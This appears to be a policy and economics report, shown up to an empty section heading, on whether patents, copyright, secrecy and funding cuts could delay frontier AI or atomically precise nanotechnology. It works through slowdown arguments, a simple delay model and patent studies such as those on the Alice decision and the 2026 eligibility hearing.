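# Could Intellectual Property and Funding Restrictions Slow Advanced AI or Nanotechnology?

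## What slowing a technology means and how it is measured

Intellectual property law and research funding both affect how fast new technologies appear. Patents, copyright and trade secrets let their owners stop other people from using an invention, a text or know-how. Funding pays for the staff and machines most modern research needs. Legislators usually intend both to speed up research, but a right to exclude can also block later inventors, and a government that pays for research can stop paying. People who worry about a particular technology have therefore asked whether the same tools could slow it down. They have mostly discussed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and advanced nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of products by positioning atoms or molecules precisely.

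People who want to slow a technology mostly want to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

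Others fear losing economic growth or a lead over rivals. The day after Amodei's first proposal became news, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. In November he credited AI with extraordinary prosperity at a summit in Shenzhen and promised to let nobody stifle it, as Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* reported. Senior Chinese advisers argue much the same. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI: "Development is paramount." Both camps need to know how much later the technology would arrive if somebody restricted the research.

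### Joy's and Grace's arguments for holding back

The case for deliberate delay is older than the present AI industry. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as one problem because each might produce things that copy themselves. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. He rejected defences as a solution. When the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of atom-by-atom manufacturing, proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. Joy instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.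 His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons.

Joy admitted that inspection would be difficult because most of the work would happen inside companies with secrets to keep. He suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make firms tolerate inspection. So in the best-known early call for relinquishment, Joy proposed using intellectual property to aid enforcement, not to slow research.

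The main objection came within months from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared the fear but thought the remedy far too broad. He argued that nanotechnology grows out of a trend towards smaller components across all of industry, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that a ban on the whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building devices that can replicate in the natural environment. Joy's precedent, the biological weapons convention, fits this narrower version better than Joy's broader one, because the states that signed it gave up a class of weapons and kept microbiology. Kurzweil warns that banned research would continue without ethics or regulation to restrain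 it, but he does not estimate how fast. Hidden laboratories cannot recruit or buy equipment openly, which would probably slow them somewhat.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the more modest claim that people worried about AI had dismissed deliberate slowing without much thought. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, counts three things as slowing: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting a category of work until there is good reason to think it safe. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* describes Amodei's recent request that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors, which would be a short halt of the third kind.

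Grace's main evidence is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also lists human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. Useful ideas can go undeveloped even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly assume. Her list shows that restraint is common, but it is much weaker evidence of how long restraint delays a technology, because for most of the entries she does not estimate how much later anything arrived, or how much of the delay came from caution and how much from cost.

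Grace begins her reply to the standard objection, that a country which slows down hands the lead to a less careful rival, with a toy game. A player gives up one unit to build the technology, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If the technology is harmless, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that the technology wipes out both players' holdings if anyone builds it. A lone builder now loses one unit on average, while neither player loses anything if both wait, so a player who trusts the other to wait should also wait. A player who expects the other to build should still build, because that reduces the expected loss from ten units to six.

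The strength of Grace's argument depends on payoffs that she says she made up. With those payoffs, mutual waiting is stable only when the chance of catastrophe is above 45 per cent, but she cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. At those odds, the argument holds only if extinction is about eight to seventeen times as bad as losing to a rival. Many people would readily accept that, but it makes the argument depend on a judgement about values as much as about strategy. Grace also gives a richer model, in which half of one side's safety work benefits the other side too. In one case of that model, the chance of doom is only 7 per cent and the best response to a racing opponent is still to go as slowly as possible.

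Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, is not convinced that governments would ever see things this way, because defecting has economic and military benefits. Belrose expects a pause in some Western countries to send the least cautious researchers to laboratories elsewhere, create illegal laboratories that rent hardware abroad, and tempt other governments to court the displaced investment. These are only predictions, but they identify the quantity that matters most for any restriction, which is how much of the lost work others take up.

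### What research needs, and what each lever restricts

Research needs people, money, equipment and access to earlier ideas, and proposed restrictions act on different ones of these. For AI, the crucial equipment is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

| Lever | What it restricts | How it might slow research |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Earlier ideas | A later inventor needs a licence and may not get one |
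| Copyright | Earlier works, including data for training AI | A developer must pay, or train on less |
| Secrecy | Earlier ideas | Outsiders have to rediscover what insiders know |
| Cuts in public funding | Money, and through it people and equipment | Laboratories hire fewer people and drop projects |
| Limits on investment or computing | Money and compute | Developers run fewer or smaller experiments |
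| Treaties | Any of these, in several countries at once | Less of the work can move abroad |

A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention. It usually lasts 20 years from filing and applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it, so an inventor who wants protection in the United States, France and Japan must apply in each (Williams 2017, *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*). In return, the inventor has to publish the invention, so a patent spreads knowledge of an idea while restricting its use.

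Copyright protects the expression of ideas in texts, images, music and software code, but not the ideas themselves. It arises automatically when the author creates the work. In the United States and the European Union, it generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only as long as its owner keeps it confidential. The protection has no fixed term, but it does not apply against a competitor who discovers the same information independently or works it out by taking apart a product bought on the open market.

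Limiting compute is the most direct way to slow AI. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* discusses a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht opposes the bill but agrees that it would interrupt the progress that depends on them. Nanotechnology has no close equivalent, and the word covers two different things. Nanoscale materials, with features roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, have been on sale for years in products such as sunscreen, which contains mineral particles, and composites, which contain carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers make them in bulk with chemistry and heat. Atomically precise manufacturing would instead use molecular machines, which Drexler called assemblers, to put each atom or molecule in its intended place, and no one has built an assembler. A rule on nanoparticles in cosmetics might cost the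 chemical industry a lot of money without delaying assemblers. Joy's essay shows how easily the two are confused. His fear of assemblers revived when he learned that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Those circuits are a different technology, though he expected their profits to draw investment into the whole field.

### Three outcomes and a simple model

People also mean different things by slowing. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which people who all considered AI dangerous could not agree on what a "pause" was. A restriction may reduce research in one country. It may change who does the research, as when American states, charities and foreign laboratories took up part of the embryonic stem cell work that the US government had declined to fund. Or it may make the technology arrive later everywhere. In this report, delay means only the last of these outcomes,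 which the other two do not guarantee.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's explanation that this is a substantial sacrifice, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But such small leads also make it likely that another developer will reach the same capability at about the same date.

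A small model, purely illustrative, connects the three outcomes. Let w be the restricting country's share of world research effort, s the share of that country's effort which the restriction stops, and r the replacement, meaning the fraction of the stopped effort that other funders, methods or countries make up. The share of effort lost worldwide is then

c = w × s × (1 − r).

Suppose that the speed of progress varies with effort to the power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed; if λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only about 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. A project that would have taken T years now takes

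T / (1 − c)^λ.

Suppose a project would take ten years (T = 10), and a country with half the world's effort (w = 0.5) stops 40 per cent of its work (s = 0.4), with λ = 0.5. If others replace 60 per cent of the lost work (r = 0.6), the world loses 8 per cent of its effort and the project takes about 10.4 years, so even this large domestic cut delays the technology by only about 5 months. With no replacement, the world loses 20 per cent of its effort and the delay is about 14 months.

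The model treats all effort as interchangeable, but a restriction might remove the one group that knew how to solve the problem. It also assumes that everyone contributes to a single shared project. If rivals work separately and the follower is a year behind, even a complete halt by the leader delays the technology by only about a year, unless the follower was relying on the leader's results. If the restriction frightens or tempts another government into spending more than the first one cut, replacement would exceed 100 per cent and the technology would arrive sooner.

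The delay also depends on how fast effort grows. The example holds effort constant for ten years, which describes AI poorly. If world effort doubled every year, the same 8 per cent loss would cause a delay of about six weeks instead of five months, since growth would quickly make up the difference. The model also leaves out anything that accumulates during a restriction. Belrose points out that graphics chips doubled in performance per dollar every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued through a ten-year pause on AI software, developers would end the pause with hardware sixteen times better for the money, and could quickly recover much of the lost ground.

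### Measuring the effect of a restriction

Delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, but only what happened can be observed. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough enabling molecular assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. It did not, although no government had relinquished the field. If one had, supporters of that decision would surely have credited it with preventing the breakthrough.

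Economists often estimate a policy's effect using difference-in-differences. They find a group that the policy affected and a similar group that it did not, measure both before and after, and subtract one change from the other. Suppose that laboratories in a restricted field go from 100 papers a year to 90, while laboratories in a comparable field go from 100 to 120. The restricted field's output fell by only 10 papers a year, but the estimated effect is a loss of 30, because the method assumes that without the policy the field would have grown as much as the comparable one. Researchers check this assumption by looking at whether the two groups moved in parallel before the policy, which helps but cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

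The method can also overstate worldwide delay when research moves between countries. If a restriction moves 20 papers' worth of research from one country to another, the first might fall from 100 papers to 80 while the second rises from 100 to 120. Comparing the two gives an effect of minus 40, although the restricting country lost only 20 papers and the world lost none. The exaggeration grows as more of the lost work is replaced elsewhere, unless the researchers choose a comparison group that the displaced work could not move to.

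Patents, papers and citations can all be counted to measure technological progress, but each count has flaws. Patents are convenient because patent offices keep good records, but they differ enormously in value. Williams notes that almost any American application would probably succeed if the applicant accepted narrow enough claims, and that one application can lead to several closely related ones. Some firms say in surveys that they leave inventions unpatented because a patent would require them to disclose the invention. A change in patent law can therefore change the number of patents without changing the number of inventions, which makes patent counts an unreliable measure of how the law affects invention. Counts of papers miss whatever companies and governments keep secret, so a laboratory that stops publishing looks like one that has stopped working. Citations give some idea of influence,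 but they take years to accumulate, and citation habits differ between fields. A paper may also be cited often because it is fashionable or because it contains mistakes.

None of these counts includes inventions that never appeared. Williams regards this as the central difficulty in the economics of patents, because to know which inventions a policy prevented, researchers would need a list of products that were scientifically feasible but that nobody brought to market.

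With AI, researchers can at least test capabilities directly. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. This estimate comes closer to measuring progress than a count of papers does, but it covers only one company and does not show how fast that company would have moved under a different policy.

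## Patents as a reward for inventing

The economic case for patents starts from the fact that inventing something often costs much more than copying it. A company may spend years and a fortune finding a new drug, but a rival that learns the formula can often copy it cheaply. Copiers then push the price down towards the cost of making each pill, and the inventor never earns back the cost of the research. A company that foresees this will not start. As Williams recounts, Kenneth Arrow and other economists argued around 1960 that inventors often capture only part of what their inventions are worth to society, so competitive markets may produce too few inventions. A patent keeps copiers out for a time, so the inventor can charge a higher price and recover the cost of the research. If this is right, weaker patents should slow invention, and a government that wanted less of some technology could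 begin by refusing to grant patents on it.

In 1969 William Nordhaus analysed what society pays for this reward. In the version of his model that Williams developed with Eric Budish and Benjamin Roin, a firm takes on a research project only if

p × min(t, T) × π ≥ c.

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the patent, T the number of years before the invention becomes obsolete, π the yearly profit while nobody else may sell it, and c the cost of the research. (The model leaves out discounting by assuming that profits grow at the discount rate.)

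Suppose that half of all projects succeed and that a successful invention stays useful for 30 years. While the patent lasts, the firm earns $10 million a year and society as a whole, including the firm, gains $15 million a year. After it expires, copiers enter, the price falls, and more people can afford the product, so society gains $20 million a year. The firm will spend up to $100 million on a project if patents last 20 years, but only up to $50 million if they last 10.

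| Cost of the research | Expected net gain to society, 10-year patent | Expected net gain to society, 20-year patent |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $235 million | $210 million |
| $80 million | None, because no firm starts | $170 million |

Halving the patent term gains $25 million on each cheap project, because prices fall ten years sooner, but loses $170 million on each expensive one. The change is a net gain only if there are at least about seven cheap projects for every expensive one. Anyone who wants to delay a technology also needs to know how many of its projects are cheap and how many are expensive, because weaker patents stop only the projects they make unprofitable.

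The formula also assumes that copying begins the day the patent ends. If rivals needed twelve years to copy the product, a 10-year patent would be worthless, and the firm would still spend up to $60 million without one. So how much patents matter depends on how quickly rivals can copy, which varies enormously between industries.

### Surveys and changes in the law

In the 1980s, Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American manufacturers which of their recent inventions they would not have developed without patents. *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) reports that the share was 60 per cent in drugs and 38 per cent in chemicals, but that companies in most other industries would have developed the great majority of their inventions anyway. British companies had given similar answers a decade earlier. They expected to cut research by 8 per cent overall, and by 64 per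 cent in pharmaceuticals, if they had to license their patents to anyone for a modest royalty.

Researchers at Yale then asked 650 research managers what protected their new products if patents did not. Across industries, managers rated moving quickly down the learning curve and good sales and service above patents. The researchers suggested that patents work better in chemistry because a molecule has clear boundaries, whereas a complicated machine contains many inventions whose patents are harder to tell apart. A team at Carnegie Mellon repeated the survey in 1994 and found that secrecy had become much more important. Neither survey covered small firms well, but a later one at Berkeley covered 1,332 young companies. Patents were the best protection according to biotechnology startups and the worst according to software startups.

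Managers may misjudge what they would have done, or may want to influence patent policy, but it would be odd if either produced such similar answers over several decades and in several countries. Economists have also studied what inventors actually did under different laws. Petra Moser examined the inventions that countries exhibited at the world's fairs of 1851 in London and 1876 in Philadelphia. The exhibits included unpatented inventions, which were the majority. Countries without patent laws exhibited many inventions, but mainly in industries where inventors could protect their work in other ways, especially by secrecy. Patent law seems to have affected what people invented more clearly than how much they invented. However, countries without patent laws may have differed in other ways too, and their inventors could still sell in countries with patent laws.

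Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter studied a 1988 reform that allowed a Japanese patent to contain several claims (statements of what it covers) instead of only one. Patent experts thought that this broadened protection, and companies immediately put more claims into each application. But in a sample of about 300 listed manufacturers, Sakakibara and Branstetter found no convincing evidence that the reform affected research. Research spending relative to company size rose by about 9 per cent, but it had been rising before the reform, and it rose less among the companies that used patents most.

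Josh Lerner studied patent reforms in 60 countries over 150 years. To avoid mistaking a change in patenting for a change in inventing, he counted applications in Great Britain, where the law was fairly stable. If Japan strengthened its patent protection and Japanese companies responded by inventing more, they should also have applied for more British patents. On average, applications in Britain from the reforming countries stayed flat or fell.

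Williams argues that studies like these, whose results look bad for the incentive theory, would tend to miss the effect even if it existed. Most inventors sell worldwide, so if a country buys 2 per cent of a product's world output, doubling the length of its patents raises the inventor's total reward by only about 2 per cent. Governments also tend to strengthen patents as part of trade deals, which expose local firms to foreign competition at the same time. This defence of the theory implies that a small country that weakened its patents would barely slow research anywhere.

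Budish, Roin and Williams therefore looked for differences in protection within one large market. Drug companies usually apply for a patent before they begin clinical trials, so every year of trials uses up a year of the patent. Trials take longer when patients live longer, because researchers must wait to see whether the drug improves survival. If patents drive research, companies should run fewer trials for the cancers that need the longest ones, and this is what happens. Patients whose cancer has spread to distant organs, who have a five-year survival rate of about 10 per cent, could enrol in around 12,000 trials, while patients with localised cancers, who have a survival rate of about 70 per cent, could enrol in only around 6,000.

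Budish and colleagues also looked at cases in which companies could run shorter trials, because early cancers might be harder to treat with drugs. They found more research in those cases. This is good evidence that companies avoid projects with long waits before the first sale. It is weaker evidence about patents, because a long trial also costs more and delays income, and some firms may be too impatient to wait even with full patent protection. The result fits the surveys, in which drug companies were the ones that said they needed patents.

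### The Alice decision

AI is mostly software, and the best test of software patents came from a US Supreme Court decision in June 2014. Alice Corporation, an Australian company, owned patents on using a computer as a trusted third party to settle trades between two other parties. The Court held in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* that this was an abstract idea and that running it on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Under the ruling, a judge first asks whether a patent is directed at an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive.

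The decision affected patents far beyond finance. *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship* (Lamberova and Ananyev, 2024) reports that American courts struck down 781 patents wholly or partly in the next five years, with more than eleven times as many such rulings as in the previous five. Companies could not easily have predicted the Supreme Court's decision, because the appeals court had split evenly on some of Alice's claims and could not agree on a single test. The decision also weakened both existing and future patents across whole fields, which is roughly what a government would do if it wanted to remove the reward for a technology.

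In *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*, Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2024) studied 1,020 listed companies with patents in the affected fields, together with their competitors. They trained a language model on applications that patent examiners had rejected because of Alice, and used it to estimate how likely each of 642,678 older patents was to fail in court. About 17 per cent looked likely to fail. They then compared companies that had more of their value at risk with those that had less, from 2011 to 2013 and from 2015 to 2017.

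All the exposed companies took out fewer patents, but their research did not fall. Large companies kept their research spending about the same and increased their sales somewhat faster. Small companies, defined as those with fewer assets than the median firm selling similar products, raised their research spending relative to sales. For a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, this ratio rose by 56 to 93 per cent of its earlier average, depending on how Acikalin and colleagues valued the patents. The small companies' operating margins fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, and their market value fell by 11 to 13 per cent relative to their assets. More startups with venture capital entered their markets.

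Acikalin and colleagues think the small companies did more research to replace the advantage they had lost. The simple incentive theory predicts the opposite, although a company that spends more to keep its position has not necessarily invented more. Part of the rise could also reflect weaker sales, because the measure divides research spending by the previous year's sales.

Josh Feng and Peyton Williams studied startups, and their result seems more encouraging. According to Lee (2026), *Written Testimony of J. John Lee*, they found that venture funding in the industries most exposed to Alice rose by 42 per cent compared with other industries that rely on patents. The rise was concentrated in industries where non-practising entities had been active. These companies, which critics call patent trolls, make money by enforcing patents and sell no products of their own. Their lawsuits seem to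 discourage investors. Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015) found less venture investment where frequent patent litigators brought more suits.

Losing patents could hurt small companies and still attract money to their industries, because a patent often benefits its owner at other companies' expense. Suppose five startups each have a patent that adds $3 million to their own value and takes $1 million from each of the other four. If one startup loses its patent, it is $3 million worse off. If all five lose their patents, each loses $3 million but regains the $4 million that the other patents took from it, for a net gain of $1 million. A new company with no patents gains $5 million, $1 million for each patent that no longer hurts it. Acikalin and colleagues measured what happened to companies that already owned patents, while Feng and Peyton Williams measured funding for whole industries, including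 startups without patents.

The same reasoning explains how *What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017) could find that patents help startups a great deal. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner, so getting a first patent is partly luck. Startups that drew a lenient examiner had on average 55 per cent higher employment growth and 80 per cent higher sales growth five years later. These startups gained a patent while everyone else's patents stayed in force, so the result does not show what would happen if everyone's became weaker. In the kind of software most affected by Alice, a startup may not gain even this individual advantage. *Do Patents Drive Investment in Software?* used a similar natural experiment on startups with business-method software and found no evidence that a patent brought them more early venture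 capital.

The 42 per cent figure still needs some caution. Venture capital moves easily between industries, which inflates such a comparison just as research moving abroad inflates a comparison between countries. If two industries had $100 million each, moving $17 million from one to the other would put the second 41 per cent ahead. Other studies of startups also disagree. Lamberova and Ananyev found that software startups raised less venture capital after Alice, mainly in late funding rounds, and that other companies bought fewer of them. But fewer startups closed and more went public, perhaps because they could defend themselves better in court. *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing* (Helmers and Love, 2025) compared patenting startups with high and low exposure to Alice and found that the more exposed ones did no better or worse.

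*Declining Patent Reliability and Venture Capital Reallocation* (Schultz, 2025) has the strongest figures on the other side. Patent-intensive industries received over half of American venture capital in 2004 and 28 per cent in 2017, and courts and Congress weakened patents several times in between. But most of that period came before Alice, and investors had other reasons to prefer internet companies. The share would also have fallen if spending on drugs and devices had grown, but more slowly than spending on software. Judging by the studies together, Alice is unlikely to have slowed software research much and may well have sped it up.

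### AI patents and the 2026 hearing

Patent offices still grant AI patents. Lee counts nearly 50,000 American ones in 2023. In recent court cases, a patent on analysing pictures of teeth with a trained neural network failed in July 2026 because the network was generic. Another, on processing speech so that machines recognise it better, survived in a California court because it improved the speech technology itself.

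The number of patents is weak evidence of why companies do AI research. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, companies said that for 82 per cent of their patented product inventions, they had applied for patents partly to stop rivals from patenting something similar. For more than half, they had applied partly to avoid lawsuits. Companies whose products combined many inventions were also more likely to want patents as bargaining chips. AI products combine many inventions, so many AI patents probably protect companies from one another's patents. A company can have good reason to want this protection even if it would have done the research without it.

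AI patents are also vulnerable in court. IPWatchdog's *On Eve of Eligibility Hearing* (2026) describes a study by Amy Semet, a law professor at Buffalo, of 14,000 AI patents that their owners took to court between 2000 and 2025. Since *Alice*, judges have ruled AI patents ineligible significantly more often than other patents, even after Semet allowed for the general rise in such rulings. The gap remained when she excluded software and telecommunications. Judges rejected AI patents for obviousness less often than other patents, which is surprising because critics usually say that AI patents combine familiar techniques. Semet thinks courts are using the eligibility test where the obviousness test would work better.

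Her sample is better evidence about lawsuits than about AI research. Non-practising entities and startups run by individual inventors bring most of the cases, and owners of the most valuable AI patents may never need to sue. The definition of AI is also broad. Even its strict version covers 860,000 patents, and frontier models can account for only a small part of them. Still, these rulings give investors reason not to rely on a patent to keep competitors from using an AI method.

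The Senate Judiciary Committee met to discuss the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act on 14 July 2026, the day after Semet published the study. According to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026), the bill would replace the exceptions judges created, including the one for abstract ideas, with a list in the statute. An invention would still have to be new, not obvious and properly described. The patents in the Alice case would remain invalid because they cover a financial process, but more AI patents would pass the first test.

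Andrei Iancu, who ran the US patent office from 2018 to 2021 and now co-chairs a group that campaigns for stronger patents, supported the bill in *Testimony of Andrei Iancu* (2026). He argued that uncertainty drives investment abroad and hurts startups most, because a patent is often the main asset they can show investors. His written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2026), add that companies which cannot rely on patents will keep their training methods and model designs secret, and that large companies are better at keeping secrets. Iancu relied partly on Acikalin and colleagues, whose results do support what he said about small companies' losses. But he told the Senate that large companies had earned higher profits after Alice, although the paper found no statistically significant gain. He also did not mention that small companies had increased their research.

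Lee, who spoke for a trade association of computer and internet companies, replied that the present rules had done no visible harm. AI companies received 30 per cent of the world's venture capital in 2022 and 61 per cent in 2025. American companies received three quarters of the AI money in 2025, nearly $200 billion. These figures rule out a collapse in investment, but they don't show how much investors would have spent under stronger patents. Lee also argued that the law is predictable, because the appeals court upholds 85 per cent of district court rulings on eligibility. That is less reassuring to inventors if most of the upheld rulings invalidate patents.

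Both witnesses said they were defending small companies, but small companies have different interests. *Strong Opposition to the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act (PERA)* (2026), a letter published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, came from organisations representing startups and independent software developers. A startup that hopes to sell its patents has reason to support the bill, while one that fears being sued has reason to oppose it.

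### What protects an investment in AI

The incentive argument applies only where copying is cheap, and copying a frontier AI model is expensive. A rival that knows roughly how a leading model works still has to buy or rent the compute to train its own, hire people who can do it, and rediscover whatever the first developer kept secret. By then the first developer may have a better model. Lead time alone seems to give little protection, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart. By Nordhaus's formula, a developer that spends $1 billion on a model and has six months before rivals match it must earn profits at a rate of $2 billion a year during those months to recover its spending. Investors apparently expect that much, or expect profits to continue afterwards because so few companies can afford to compete. Lee notes that Anthropic, founded in 2021,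 recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Patents that courts so readily strike down are unlikely to explain such sums.

Patents probably matter more to small companies that sell narrow applications built on another developer's model. These companies lack the large amounts of compute that would make it hard for rivals to compete, and a larger company can copy their products quickly. Weaker patents might discourage some of these companies, but such companies do not train the most capable models. They contribute to those models mainly by paying the developers that train them.

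Even on a fairly generous guess about how much patents matter, abolishing them would cause only a small delay. Suppose that a country with half the world's AI research abolished AI patents, that this stopped 5 per cent of the country's AI research, and that others replaced half of the loss. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier ten-year example, the technology would arrive about three weeks later. After Alice, exposed companies did not cut their research, so there could be no delay, or the technology could even arrive sooner.

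Nanotechnology is closer to chemistry, where companies say they need patents, and weaker protection might well reduce research on new nanoscale materials. But atomically precise manufacturing is too far from the market for patents to offer much reward. A patent filed in 2000 on part of an assembler would have expired in 2020, before anyone had an assembler to sell.

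## Patents as an obstacle to later research

Strong patents can slow research because most inventions improve on earlier ones, and the improver may need a licence. Weak patents can also slow it by removing a reward for inventing. In the early 1990s the economist Suzanne Scotchmer analysed how the law should divide the profit between the first inventor and those who improve on the invention.

Suppose that a basic invention costs $50 million to develop and earns only $30 million on its own, but enables an improvement that costs $40 million and earns $80 million. Together they cost $90 million and earn $110 million, so they are worth doing. The first inventor will start only if patents are strong enough to secure at least $20 million in licence fees from the improver, but the improver will not go ahead if patents are so strong that the licence costs more than $40 million. Sampat concludes that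 theory alone cannot show whether stronger patents help or hurt when inventions build on one another.

The timing of the negotiation also matters. If the improver spends its $40 million before asking for a licence, the patent owner could demand $70 million, and the improver would still be better off paying than abandoning the product. An improver that foresees this may never start. Jerry Green and Scotchmer showed in 1995 that the problem disappears if the two sides agree on a licence before the research begins and bargain efficiently.

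### When bargaining fails

Their result follows the reasoning of Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely will find any deal that benefits them both, whoever owns the right at the start. A patent owner who refuses to license a profitable improvement gives up royalties. Edmund Kitch, a law professor, had gone further in 1977, comparing a patent on a basic invention to a prospector's claim on land. A single owner can decide who works on which improvement, whereas without an owner several companies may race to make the same one, or each may hold back for fear that another will finish first.

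Bargaining can fail because the two sides know different things. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman model a patent owner who does not know what an improvement is worth, and two companies that do know and could each develop it. Suppose development costs $60 million and the improvement is worth either $70 million or $100 million. The owner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to one of the companies. That company will pay a $10 million fee in either case, but a $40 million fee only if the improvement is worth $100 million. If the chance of that is above 25 per cent, the owner earns more on average by charging the higher fee, but then nobody develops an improvement worth $70 million.

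Without a patent on the basic invention, nobody needs a licence, but each company fears that the other will do the same research and patent the improvement first. If the improvement is worth v and the research costs S, each company invests with probability 2(v − S)/v, because at that probability the expected gain from being the only investor equals the expected loss from duplicated research. If the research costs $60 million, the probability is 80 per cent for an improvement worth $100 million and 29 per cent for one worth $70 million.

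| Chance that the improvement is worth $100 million | Chance that someone develops it if the basic invention has a patent | Chance if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 94 per cent |

The same patent can help or hurt later research. It hurts most when the owner is very unsure what later work will be worth, which must be common in new fields. Even when the owner and a later inventor reach a deal, they may reach it late. Galasso and Schankerman cite a model by Koo and Wright in which a patent doesn't block later inventions but leads the next inventor to delay development.

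Negotiation gets harder when one product needs licences from many owners. Suppose a device sells for $100, costs $85 to develop and make, and uses seven patents with seven different owners. If each owner asks for $3, the royalties add up to $21 and the maker loses $6 on every device, a problem economists call royalty stacking. If each asked for $2, the maker would earn $1 and every owner would earn something. But no single owner can make the device profitable by lowering its own royalty, because even if it asked for nothing, the other six would still take $18.

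In 1998 the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that biomedical research was heading for a general version of this problem, which they called an anticommons. An anticommons is a resource that goes to waste because many owners can each keep everyone else out. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep others out. Heller and Eisenberg feared that universities and companies were patenting gene fragments and research tools that later scientists would need to use together.

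### What happened when patents fell

Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones reveals little, because people patent the more promising ones. Galasso and Schankerman got round this by using a lottery inside the American court system. A computer assigns three judges at random to each case in the appeals court that handles patents. The most lenient judge voted to strike down patents in 24 per cent of cases and the harshest in 76 per cent, so an owner can lose a patent through bad luck that has nothing to do with the technology. Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008, of which 39 per cent struck down at least part of a patent. They then counted how often other owners' patents cited each disputed patent over the next five years. (Applicants must cite a relevant earlier patent even after a court has struck it down.)

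Invalidating a patent in court raised later citations to it by about 50 per cent. The increase began only after two years, which fits new research better than publicity from the court case. The disputed patents received about nine later citations on average, so the gain was perhaps four more patents for each one invalidated. The 50 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 120 per cent.

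The effect also varied widely by field. After a patent was invalidated, citations roughly quadrupled in medical instruments and biotechnology and roughly tripled in computers and electronics, although the electronics result disappeared when Galasso and Schankerman analysed that field separately. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Products in the affected fields combine many parts whose patents have different owners, so royalty stacking should be worst there. Galasso and Schankerman could also count new products in medical instruments and drugs. Applications to sell medical devices rose after a patent was invalidated, but the number of clinical trials of drugs did not change significantly.

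Almost all the extra citations came from small companies citing large companies' patents. When a large company lost a patent, citations from small companies rose by about 520 per cent. Two large companies can usually settle a dispute by trading licences, because each owns patents that the other needs, but a small company has little to trade.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary patents, since only about one patent in 2,000 reaches such a ruling and those are unusually valuable. The increase was also significant only among American inventors, so the patents may have delayed American companies more than they delayed the world. The owner had already made the invention by the time the court acted, and Galasso and Schankerman point out that refusing to grant the patent at all would also have weakened the reason to invent.

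### Genes and telephones

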